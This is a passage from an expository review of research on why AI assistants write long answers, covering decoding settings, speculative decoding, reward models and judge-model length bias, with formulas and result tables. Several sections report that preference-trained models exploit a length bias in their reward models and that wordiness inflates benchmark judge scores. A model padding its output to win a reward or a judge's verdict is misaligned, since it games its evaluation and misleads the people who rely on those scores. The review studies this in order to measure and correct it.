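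Cao and colleagues measured entropy, which could affect length in either direction. A text that becomes incoherent may never reach a natural ending, or it may break off early. The good sample lengths in translation are reassuring for single sentences, where few errors can accumulate, but much less so for answers of a thousand tokens.

### From translation models to assistants

Exact search also tended to return empty texts with larger models. Yoshida and colleagues searched three versions of LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, for the most probable answer to each of 1,000 instructions. Two of the versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, were fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table also includes two smaller models from the same study and the other systems that Stahlberg and Byrne tested.

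| Model | Task | Most probable text is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (Stahlberg and Byrne) | Translation | 47.7% |
| Convolutional network (Stahlberg and Byrne) | Translation | 41.2% |
| Large transformer (Stahlberg and Byrne) | Translation | 25.8% |
| MarianMT (Yoshida and colleagues) | Translation | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (Yoshida and colleagues) | Completing stories | 28.7% |
| LLaMA 7B (Yoshida and colleagues) | Instructions | 70.7% |
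| Alpaca 7B (Yoshida and colleagues) | Instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco 7B (Yoshida and colleagues) | Instructions | 7.7% |

Fine-tuning on complete answers meant that the most probable answer was empty much less often, but it was still sometimes empty or useless. For Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts where it was still empty were generally open-ended. Some of the nonempty answers were useless too. Guanaco's often copied part of the prompt, and Alpaca's was a "no output" placeholder for 46 of the 1,000 prompts.

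These results do little to explain why current assistants write so much. Searching for the most probable output favours short texts, and assistants normally sample their answers, with various settings, instead of searching. Greedy decoding is a closer parallel because it made outputs too long in open-ended tasks, but Riley and Chiang observed this in small models with a strong tendency to repeat themselves.

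Assistants are also trained differently from translation systems. A translation system learns from the same kind of text as its references, and the systems in these studies had only likelihood training. An assistant starts from general documents and usually ends with preference training, which doesn't aim to match human texts. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning as a whole lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text. Plain samples from a finished assistant may therefore differ in length from its fine-tuning examples even if the likelihood stage worked perfectly.

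The diagnostic still applies if researchers can sample from the model after each stage of training and compare the output lengths with those in that stage's data. Few developers of leading assistants publish either the intermediate models or the data, so outside researchers can run the full comparison only on open models.

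## Experiments that change only the decoding

The most direct way to test whether decoding affects length is to change one decoding setting while keeping the model and prompts fixed. Any consistent difference in length must then come from that setting. Most such experiments report a relative length, which is the mean output length under the new setting divided by the mean under the old one. Relative length differs from the length ratio, which compares a model's output with a human reference.

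### How temperature acts on stopping

A temperature of T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the stop token has probability s and the other tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

stopping probability at temperature T = s^(1/T) / (s^(1/T) + p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

The result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

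| Stop token | Other tokens | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One at 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.045 | Never stops |
| 0.01 | 100 at 0.0099 each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Stops at once |
| 0.9 | 1,000 at 0.0001 each | 0.99999 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Stops at once |

If the stop token has probability 0.01 and a single other token has the remaining 0.99, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the stopping probability to about 0.0001. If every position were like this, the mean length would rise from 100 tokens to about 9,800. If the 0.99 is instead spread evenly over 100 tokens, the stopping probability stays near 0.01, because each of them is about as probable as the stop token.

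The last row more closely resembles the natural end of an answer, where stopping is by far the most probable choice but the large vocabulary includes many unlikely alternatives. A temperature of 1.5 makes each alternative about 20 times more probable before rescaling. Their combined probability then exceeds that of the stop token, so the model usually writes past the ending.

Truncation can matter as much as temperature. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the first case, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the token with probability 0.99, so the output never ends. In the last case, it removes half of the unlikely alternatives and makes stopping slightly more probable.

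### Measured effects of temperature

At ordinary settings, temperature has had little effect on length. Jiao and colleagues' data include GPT-4o's answers to HotpotQA questions at temperature 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, and at 0.7. The fitted location, a length that about 37% of answers don't exceed, rose from 25.6 to 26.2 words, with overlapping 95% intervals. The fitted scale rose from 13.56 to 14.20. These parameters imply that the median answer grew from about 31.0 to 31.8 words. Jiao and colleagues conclude that higher temperatures produce longer answers with greater extremes, but the longest answer to the plain questions fell from 741 words to 680.

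In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature to check their training results. Before that training, they gave four open models 120 competition mathematics problems and drew eight answers to each. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at higher temperatures on GSM8K (primary-school mathematics problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

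| Model | Task | Temperatures | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 0 to 0.7 | 1.03 (median) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Competition mathematics | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Competition mathematics | 0.7 to 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Competition mathematics | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.01 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Competition mathematics | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K and LiveCodeBench | 1.0 to 1.2 or 1.5 | 1.02–1.04 |
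| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 1.0 to 1.5 | 3.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LiveCodeBench | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.82 |

The large increases all come from GPT-OSS-20B at temperatures above 1. On GSM8K at temperature 1.5, 48% of its outputs reached the 2,048-token cap, and its accuracy fell to 31%, from 97% at temperature 1.0. The model averaged 322 tokens on these problems in the main experiment. If that baseline also applies here, the outputs that finished averaged about 550 tokens, 1.7 times the usual length, and the capped outputs account for most of the increase. This looks more like a breakdown than ordinary wordiness. But at 1.2, outputs were 27% longer with almost no change in accuracy, so some lengthening can happen without a breakdown.

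Qwen3-8B's output length hardly changed even at temperature 1.5. The length cap would have hidden part of any increase, since a quarter of the model's GSM8K outputs had already reached it at temperature 1.0. But the rest averaged about 1,040 tokens, so they had room to almost double. Top-p truncation can't explain the difference between the two models either, because Wang and colleagues turned it off by setting top-p to 1. The difference probably comes from the models' own probabilities, as in the worked example, although nobody has compared their stopping probabilities directly.

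### Speculative decoding with exact verification

Speculative decoding is a way of speeding up generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for a token x and q(x) the draft model's. The exact version accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x))

At the first rejection, speculative decoding discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token x with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p(x) is the large model's probability for x and q(x) is the draft model's. Accepted drafts contribute min(p(x), q(x)) to the chance of writing x, and replacements contribute max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The two add up to exactly p(x).

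Speculative decoding also preserves the large model's probability of stopping. Suppose the large model gives stopping a probability of 0.2 and continuing 0.8, while the draft model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The draft model proposes stopping 10% of the time, and the acceptance rule always accepts that proposal. The rule accepts a proposal to continue with probability 8/9, so another 10% of all cases end in a rejection, and the stop token always replaces the rejected proposal. The total probability of stopping is therefore 20%, the same as under the large model.

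Exact verification therefore preserves the whole distribution of lengths, whatever the draft model. As a check, Wang and colleagues changed the number of drafted tokens from six to values between two and ten, and relative lengths stayed between 0.96 and 1.06. Speculative decoding is now standard in the software companies use to run models, but its exact form cannot cause long answers.

### Relaxed verification

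Relaxed rules accept some tokens that the exact rule would reject, which gives more accepted tokens per pass but loses the guarantee on the output. If the rule in the example above accepted every token from the draft model, the stopping probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the mean length would double from 5 to 10 tokens. A draft model that was more likely to stop than the large one would shorten the output.

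Wang and colleagues compared five relaxed rules with exact verification, using 12 pairings of a large model and a draft model on six sets of prompts, for a total of 360 comparisons. With each rule at its most relaxed setting, the median length relative to exact verification was 1.08 and the mean was 1.54. Outputs were longer in 248 comparisons. The 95% interval for relative length was entirely above 1 in 172 comparisons and entirely below 1 in 67.

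The mean is so much higher than the median because a few combinations produced extremely long outputs. The CACTUS rule made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 4.0 to 13.2 times as much when paired with either of two EAGLE-type draft models, which are small add-ons that take the large model's internal states as input. Without those two pairings, the mean over all rules falls from 1.54 to 1.22.

The draft model mattered more than the task. The table gives the mean for some of the pairings, taken over all five rules and six sets of prompts.

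| Large model | Draft model | Mean relative length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | EAGLE-3 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | EAGLE-3 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues traced the tokens for GPT-OSS-20B. Under four of the five rules, the tokens that only relaxed verification accepted had a median probability of 0.01 to 0.09 in the large model, compared with 0.78 to 0.93 for the tokens that both kinds of verification accepted. The remaining rule mostly accepted the large model's most probable or second most probable token, and its outputs were slightly shorter on average across all 12 pairings (0.96).

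Raising the temperature also admits more improbable tokens, and it too lengthened this model's outputs. The two results suggest that unlikely tokens lead to longer text in some models, but Wang and colleagues note that they don't explain why. Exact repetition doesn't generally explain the added length. At most 2.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's tokens in any comparison were inside a repeated run of 50 tokens, against 1.9% with exact verification. Qwen3-8B did loop under one rule, where the share reached 15% on competition mathematics.

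Accuracy fell by at least two percentage points in 132 of the 144 comparisons where length clearly increased and accuracy was measured. Users normally can't see whether a commercial assistant uses a relaxed rule, so outside researchers can't tell how much such rules affect the answers people see.

### Choosing among several candidates

Another kind of decoding draws several complete answers and keeps one. Its effect on length depends on how much the candidates differ in length. If lengths follow a normal distribution, the longest of 30 answers averages about 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. Shi and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 14.5% of the mean for Qwen3-32B, so always choosing the longest of 30 would make outputs about 30% longer. In the data of Perez-Ramirez and colleagues, the standard deviation ranged from 7% to 45% of the mean, so the increase would be between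 14% and 92%.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz suggested for translation, keeps the candidate that agrees best with the others according to some measure of similarity or quality. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) applied it to five Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models on 805 instructions, with 30 candidates drawn at a temperature of 0.3. When a judge model compared the candidates, the chosen answers were longer on average than those from greedy decoding or beam search, and longer than those the same judge chose by scoring each candidate alone. Choosing by the similarity scores of an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, gave much longer answers, as did taking the longest candidate.

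Length alone didn't improve the answers. In a length-adjusted comparison with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers, choosing the longest candidate lowered the win rate by 3.5 percentage points relative to greedy decoding, while choosing by agreement, as scored by the judge, raised it by 3.6. Wu and colleagues suggest that the judge gives higher scores to more detailed answers. If so, the extra length comes from the judge's scoring, much as a reward model's scoring can affect length during training. Choosing by a measure such as ROUGE's F1 score should instead favour candidates of about average length, since it penalises both missing and surplus words.

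### Repetition penalties and forced minimums

A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Suppose the stop token has probability 0.2 at the end of each sentence, and every other likely token has appeared before. A penalty that halves the weight of those tokens raises the stopping probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.33, which shortens the mean output from five sentences to three. The penalty can also break a loop that would otherwise continue until the output reached the length cap. But if the software also penalizes tokens that appear in the prompt, and earlier messages there end with stop tokens, the penalty may apply to the stop token too and make the answer longer.

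The experimental evidence is much weaker than the theory. Quan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts*, tried to get longer outputs by randomly drawing the temperature and repetition penalty from 0 to 2 and top-p from 0 to 1. They also set a high minimum length, which prevents the model from stopping before that point. Because all of these settings changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the repetition penalty.

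Quan and colleagues found a limit to what decoding can achieve. At default settings, the four models they tested struggled to write more than 2,000 words even when the prompt asked for more. Changing the settings produced longer texts, but human ratings of their quality fell sharply beyond about 2,000 words, even though GPT-4o had selected the best 1% of the outputs for rating. Quan and colleagues attribute the limit to training, in which most example answers are short. The models of 2024 could therefore be too brief when asked for long documents, even though people were already complaining about wordy answers to simple questions.

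### Output caps

A cap can only shorten an output, so it can't directly cause excess length, but it can hide the effect of other settings. Relaxed verification raised the share of outputs that reached the cap in 208 of the 360 comparisons. The median share was 11% with relaxed verification and 4% with exact verification, so the true increases in length are probably larger than the measured ones. For two pairings, Wang and colleagues also compared only the prompts on which both versions finished. This changed the relative length by no more than 0.1 in 45 of 60 comparisons.

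Caps affect reasoning models more seriously, because these models may reach the limit before they begin the final answer. Wang and colleagues reran 1,132 outputs in which the model was still reasoning near the cap, and inserted the token that closes the reasoning. The number of correct answers rose from 126 to 439. But 515 of the outputs still reached the cap, because the model resumed its reasoning or rewrote its solution after the inserted token.

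### Reasoning text and final answers

Most of the extra text in these experiments was reasoning. In 25 of 30 comparisons for one GPT-OSS-20B pairing, at least 92% of the extra characters were in the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the median share was over 90%. The one exception was on competition problems, where Qwen3-8B's final answers became 9.4 times as long under CACTUS. In 11 of the 30 outputs, the model had closed its reasoning and then opened it again, so reasoning text was counted as part of the answer.

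The final answer can grow even when most of the added tokens are reasoning. Suppose an output has 800 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer. If a new setting adds 500 tokens, 92% of them to the reasoning, the answer grows by 40 tokens, or 20%.

The position of the extra reasoning depended on the difficulty of the problem. On GSM8K, among problems solved under both kinds of verification, 50% of GPT-OSS-20B's extra tokens and 82% of Qwen3-8B's came after the model had already written the correct answer. On competition problems, at least 59% came before it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has no separate reasoning, so its very large increases in length were in the answer itself.

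### Whether greedy decoding makes models wordier

Greedy decoding is a plausible cause of excess length because it produced overlong text on open-ended tasks in Riley and Chiang's experiments. If it has the same effect on current assistants, many benchmark results overstate the excess length people see in practice, since researchers often use greedy decoding (temperature 0) to make results repeatable.

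The limited evidence from assistants points the other way. GPT-4o's answers were slightly shorter at temperature 0 than at 0.7. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, greedy answers were shorter than those chosen by agreement. The models tested on competition mathematics did not write consistently more at temperature 0.6 or 0.7 than at 1.0, but none of them ran with greedy decoding.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems, all with greedy decoding. On the 115 problems where small models did better than large ones, the large models wrote an average of 202 tokens and the small ones 127. Because the decoding rule was the same, this difference isn't evidence that greedy decoding lengthens answers. Asking the large models to be brief cut their median output on these problems from 197 tokens to 78, so greedy decoding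 doesn't prevent short answers.

Greedy decoding may still cause long outputs in models that tend to repeat themselves, or in long reasoning, where a loop has more chances to begin. GPT-4o's short factual answers are a poor test of either case. A better test would compare greedy decoding with plain sampling on the same prompts, set a high limit on output length, and count the outputs that reach it without finishing.

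### Missing comparisons with human references

None of these experiments measured the outputs against human texts for the same prompts. A relative length can be converted into a length ratio only if the ratio under the old setting is known:

new length ratio = old length ratio × relative length

If a model's plain samples are already 1.5 times as long as the references, a setting with a relative length of 1.08 raises the ratio to 1.62. Decoding then accounts for only a small part of the excess, whereas it would account for all of it if the plain samples matched the references in length. The experiments also do not measure length tracking, which a decoding rule could weaken without changing the average length.

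Indirect evidence suggests that ordinary decoding settings are not the main cause of the length mismatch. Among the models that reviewed conference papers at temperature 0, one wrote 2.7 times as much as another. In tests on mathematics and factual questions, varying the temperature within its usual range changed average length by about 3% at most. This evidence is limited because those tasks may constrain length more than a review or a personal reflection does.

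A direct test would extend the plain-sampling diagnostic to a current assistant. For each prompt, researchers would compare the lengths of plain samples, greedy outputs and outputs at the developer's recommended settings with the lengths of several human answers, counting reasoning and visible text separately.

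## Experiments on reward models and rater preferences

Ordinary decoding settings change length too little to explain answers several times as long as human ones, so the next possible cause to consider is preference training. For it to be a cause, raters or reward models must score longer answers higher, and training on those scores must make a model write more. Researchers have tested both conditions.

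### How a slight preference grows

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' reward scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the best-fitting score for the longer answer is about 0.2 points higher, because ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2.

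Reinforcement learning can turn this small advantage into a large change in behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for a perfectly optimised model, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If β is 0.04, an advantage of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by exp(5), or about 150.

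The effect on average length depends on how much the lengths varied before training. If they follow a normal distribution and every extra token adds the same amount to the reward, then

new mean length = old mean length + (reward per token × variance of length) / β

Suppose the starting model's answers to a prompt average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 30, and each extra 50 tokens adds 0.2 points to an answer's reward, or 0.004 points per token. The mean then rises by 0.004 × 900 / 0.04 = 90 tokens, to 190. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and real rewards aren't linear in length, but a 55% preference for longer answers could in principle almost double the output's length.

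### Reinforcement learning in 2023

Singhal and colleagues ran the most thorough early test, using Llama-7B and three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. StackExchange pairs answers to technical questions and treats the one with more upvotes as better. RLCD consists of conversations in which a model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction designed to make it worse.

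For each set, they trained a reward model and used it to further train a fine-tuned model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, setting β to 0.04. The win rates in the table are how often simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, chose the PPO-trained model's answer over the fine-tuned model's.

| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before reinforcement learning (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
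| Mean length after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The true increase on StackExchange is unknown because the researchers cut outputs off at 256 tokens. The mean was 257, which implies that nearly every answer reached the cap.

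To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained within bins. The average reward had risen because training made the answers longer, and longer answers already scored higher.

For WebGPT and StackExchange, answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped, so few bins contained enough answers from both stages. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a drift penalty three times as strong, which gave shares of 15%, 57% and 19%. The exact shares are uncertain, but length accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD in both analyses.

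This analysis doesn't show that the added text was padding. A longer answer may contain more useful material, and the method treats the effect of anything correlated with length as an effect of length.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for StackExchange and 120 for RLCD. Models trained on this reward did about as well with the simulated raters as models trained on the learned reward.

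The raters did not always prefer longer text, however. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. When the researchers removed the drift penalty, its outputs grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53%. They suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, which the starting model would rarely write, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive answers.

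The result is therefore stronger evidence against the learned reward models than against long answers. Training on thousands of preference judgments gave little or no advantage over using a target length, according to these simulated raters, which may also have had a length bias.

### Changing the training and the preference data

Several changes to the reinforcement learning reduced the growth in output length but did not stop it. On WebGPT, a stronger drift penalty, rescaled rewards and the removal of overlong outputs from training each cut the mean length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. This was still above the starting length of 100, and rewards were lower than with standard training. A direct penalty on length worked only on RLCD, where outputs averaged 72 tokens. On the other two datasets, the reward did not rise during training.

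The reward models were a more promising target. Raters had chosen the longer answer in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of StackExchange pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

In the balancing experiment, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each length difference. They then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

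| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Output length, original data (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Output length, balanced data (tokens) | No result | 148 | 82 |

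On StackExchange, balancing the preference data cut the outputs from the cap to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203. The simulated raters chose these shorter answers over the standard ones 57% of the time. Both runs used the same starting model and training method, so the change in preference data must have caused the difference in length. This is the study's clearest evidence that the reward can determine how much a model writes.

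The human-written answers in the StackExchange preference pairs averaged 236 tokens. Relative to that average, the length ratio was 0.86 before reinforcement learning, at least 1.09 after it, and 0.63 with balanced data. These ratios are approximate because the human answers were not to the test questions. They suggest that removing the length correlation won't necessarily bring a model to human length. The remaining correlation of −0.09 may even have shortened the outputs, since optimisation can also amplify a slight preference for brevity.

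On RLCD, the length correlation persisted despite the balancing, and outputs still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length.

To find out why balancing could fail, the researchers tracked how confidently a reward model separated each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. In most of the pairs it separated confidently and correctly, the longer answer had won. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. The reward model may therefore learn to use length from a small number of easy pairs, even if the data as a whole are balanced.

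Weakening a reward model's correlation with length doesn't necessarily shorten outputs. Singhal and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different question. On RLCD, this lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 with no loss of accuracy, but outputs after reinforcement learning averaged 112 tokens, compared with 94 without the added pairs.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen answers. When the researchers trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and the language model trained with it didn't produce longer outputs. A short refusal is usually harmless, so the effect on length depends on what raters judge.

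### What people and judge models choose

A preference for longer answers counts as length bias only when the answers are of equal quality. Equal quality is hard to establish for open-ended questions because longer answers often contain more information.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a draw if the two verdicts differed. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. Saito and colleagues point out that the longer answers may simply have been better.

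They therefore compared GPT-4 with human raters on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between conversations. The human raters also favoured longer answers overall. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The researchers measured the difference as

verbosity bias = error rate when people chose the shorter answer − error rate when people chose the longer answer

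The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

Part of this difference could arise without any bias in the judge, because human choices contain mistakes. Suppose that the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and that people identify the better answer 70% of the time. They would then be wrong in 39% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 22% of the pairs where they chose the longer one. A judge that was always right would disagree with them in those pairs, and so would show a "bias" of 0.17. A second group of human raters would provide a fairer baseline for GPT-4's 0.328.

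Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) make the case for longer answers in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide answer quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information the answer contains. Their tests used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline answer. GPT-4 wrote both answers and judged them, so an unaltered answer has a win rate of 50%.

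With GPT-4 as the judge, answers written under an instruction to be detailed won 66.3% of the time, and concise ones 16.0%. But answers filled with broad, unrelated detail won only 9.3%, and a normal answer pasted three times won 13.0%, so GPT-4 didn't reward length alone. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the verdict mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

Human raters gave similar verdicts in the 2024 version of *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, choosing detailed answers over the baseline 61.6% of the time and concise answers over it 10.8% of the time. People may therefore want some of the extra text that preference training produces, at least when they compare answers side by side.

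These tests rule out only a crude form of length bias. An accurate but unnecessary paragraph, such as the history of penicillin in reply to a question about who discovered it, is a less obvious fault than an answer pasted three times. A rater may also take length as a sign of thoroughness when the content is hard to check, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests.

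### Length-controlled win rates

If judges favour longer answers, developers can improve a benchmark score by making a model wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to correct for this by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model, they fitted

P(model wins) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction)

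Here d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The other two terms represent the general difference between the models and the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, and the tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts little more than a large one. Setting d to zero removes the length term and gives the length-controlled win rate.

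The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. One GPT-4 version's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement is less certain because it is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07.

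The new ranking also suggested that some developers had benefited from the judge's preference for length. Open models with preference training lost the most places, while proprietary models, whose answers were often shorter, generally rose. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places.

The adjustment can remove real quality along with the bias. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three instructions in the human study by Hu and colleagues. For the last column, they replaced the usual baseline with one from the same 200-word length band as the answer.

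| Instruction | Human raters | GPT-4 judge | Length-controlled | Human raters, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

With the usual baseline, the raw GPT-4 verdicts were closer to the human verdicts than the length-controlled rates were. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against the correction. But the length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with the last column. The length-controlled rate is much closer to that column for the first two instructions, but still almost ten points too low for the third.

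Human raters' preferences also weakened when lengths were similar, but they didn't disappear. This change can't show how much of the original preference was bias, because a longer baseline also tends to contain more information.

Controlling for length doesn't remove every advantage of choosing the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one Llama-3-8B model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

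### Reward models in 2026

Length is easier to separate from quality in mathematics, because a solution can get longer while its final answer stays the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on GSM8K problems. For each problem, they used an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

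They then tried to remove the length signal from the reward models' internal states. They averaged the internal states for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the length direction. Before each reward model computed its score, they subtracted the part of its internal state along this direction. The table shows how often each reward model chose the correct solution.

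| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, length signal removed | Verbose, length signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, is biased toward longer answers. It did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer. Removing the length signal returned its accuracy to roughly chance.

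The four newer reward models have the opposite problem. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid favouring long answers, and they now often score a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Removing the length signal recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of the models, with almost no change on concise solutions. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

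Giving a needlessly long solution a lower score is reasonable, but ranking it below a wrong one is harder to defend. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions, so it may also have introduced mistakes or confusing explanations. The improvement after removing one direction suggests that length caused much of the effect.

The direction of the bias also depends on the prompts. Fein and colleagues had the reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval instructions. Within a prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.17 for DeBERTa and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the newer models. Three of the four newer models slightly favoured longer answers here, although they had penalised verbose mathematics. These correlations are all far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and different models to write the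 answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

Even a weak correlation can matter after strong optimisation. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the increase in mean length, in standard deviations of length, is

correlation × standard deviation of the reward / β

With a correlation of 0.1, a reward spread of one point and a β of 0.04, the mean rises by 2.5 standard deviations. The scale of the reward therefore matters as much as the correlation, and a test that only ranks answers does not measure that scale.

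Removing the length signal had little effect on how well the newer reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to GSM8K problems. Average accuracy across all five reward models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. Length bias that is obvious in a test with deliberately lengthened solutions may therefore have little effect on accuracy when the candidates are ordinary samples.

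*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also found a clear length preference that had little effect on accuracy. On a test of utilitarian judgments, each extra token in an answer raised the log-odds of a reward model choosing it by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens multiplied the odds by two to four. Yet the models' estimated accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of their raw accuracy.

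### From reward model scores to longer outputs

Fein and colleagues didn't train language models with these rewards, so their results don't show how output length would change. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) took that step in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They had a reward model pick the best and worst of five existing answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on these pairs with DPO, which learns directly from preferences. The first two columns of figures show how accurately each reward model picked the better answer on a separate benchmark, depending on whether that answer was the longer or the shorter one. The last two show mean output length on AlpacaEval, presumably in characters.

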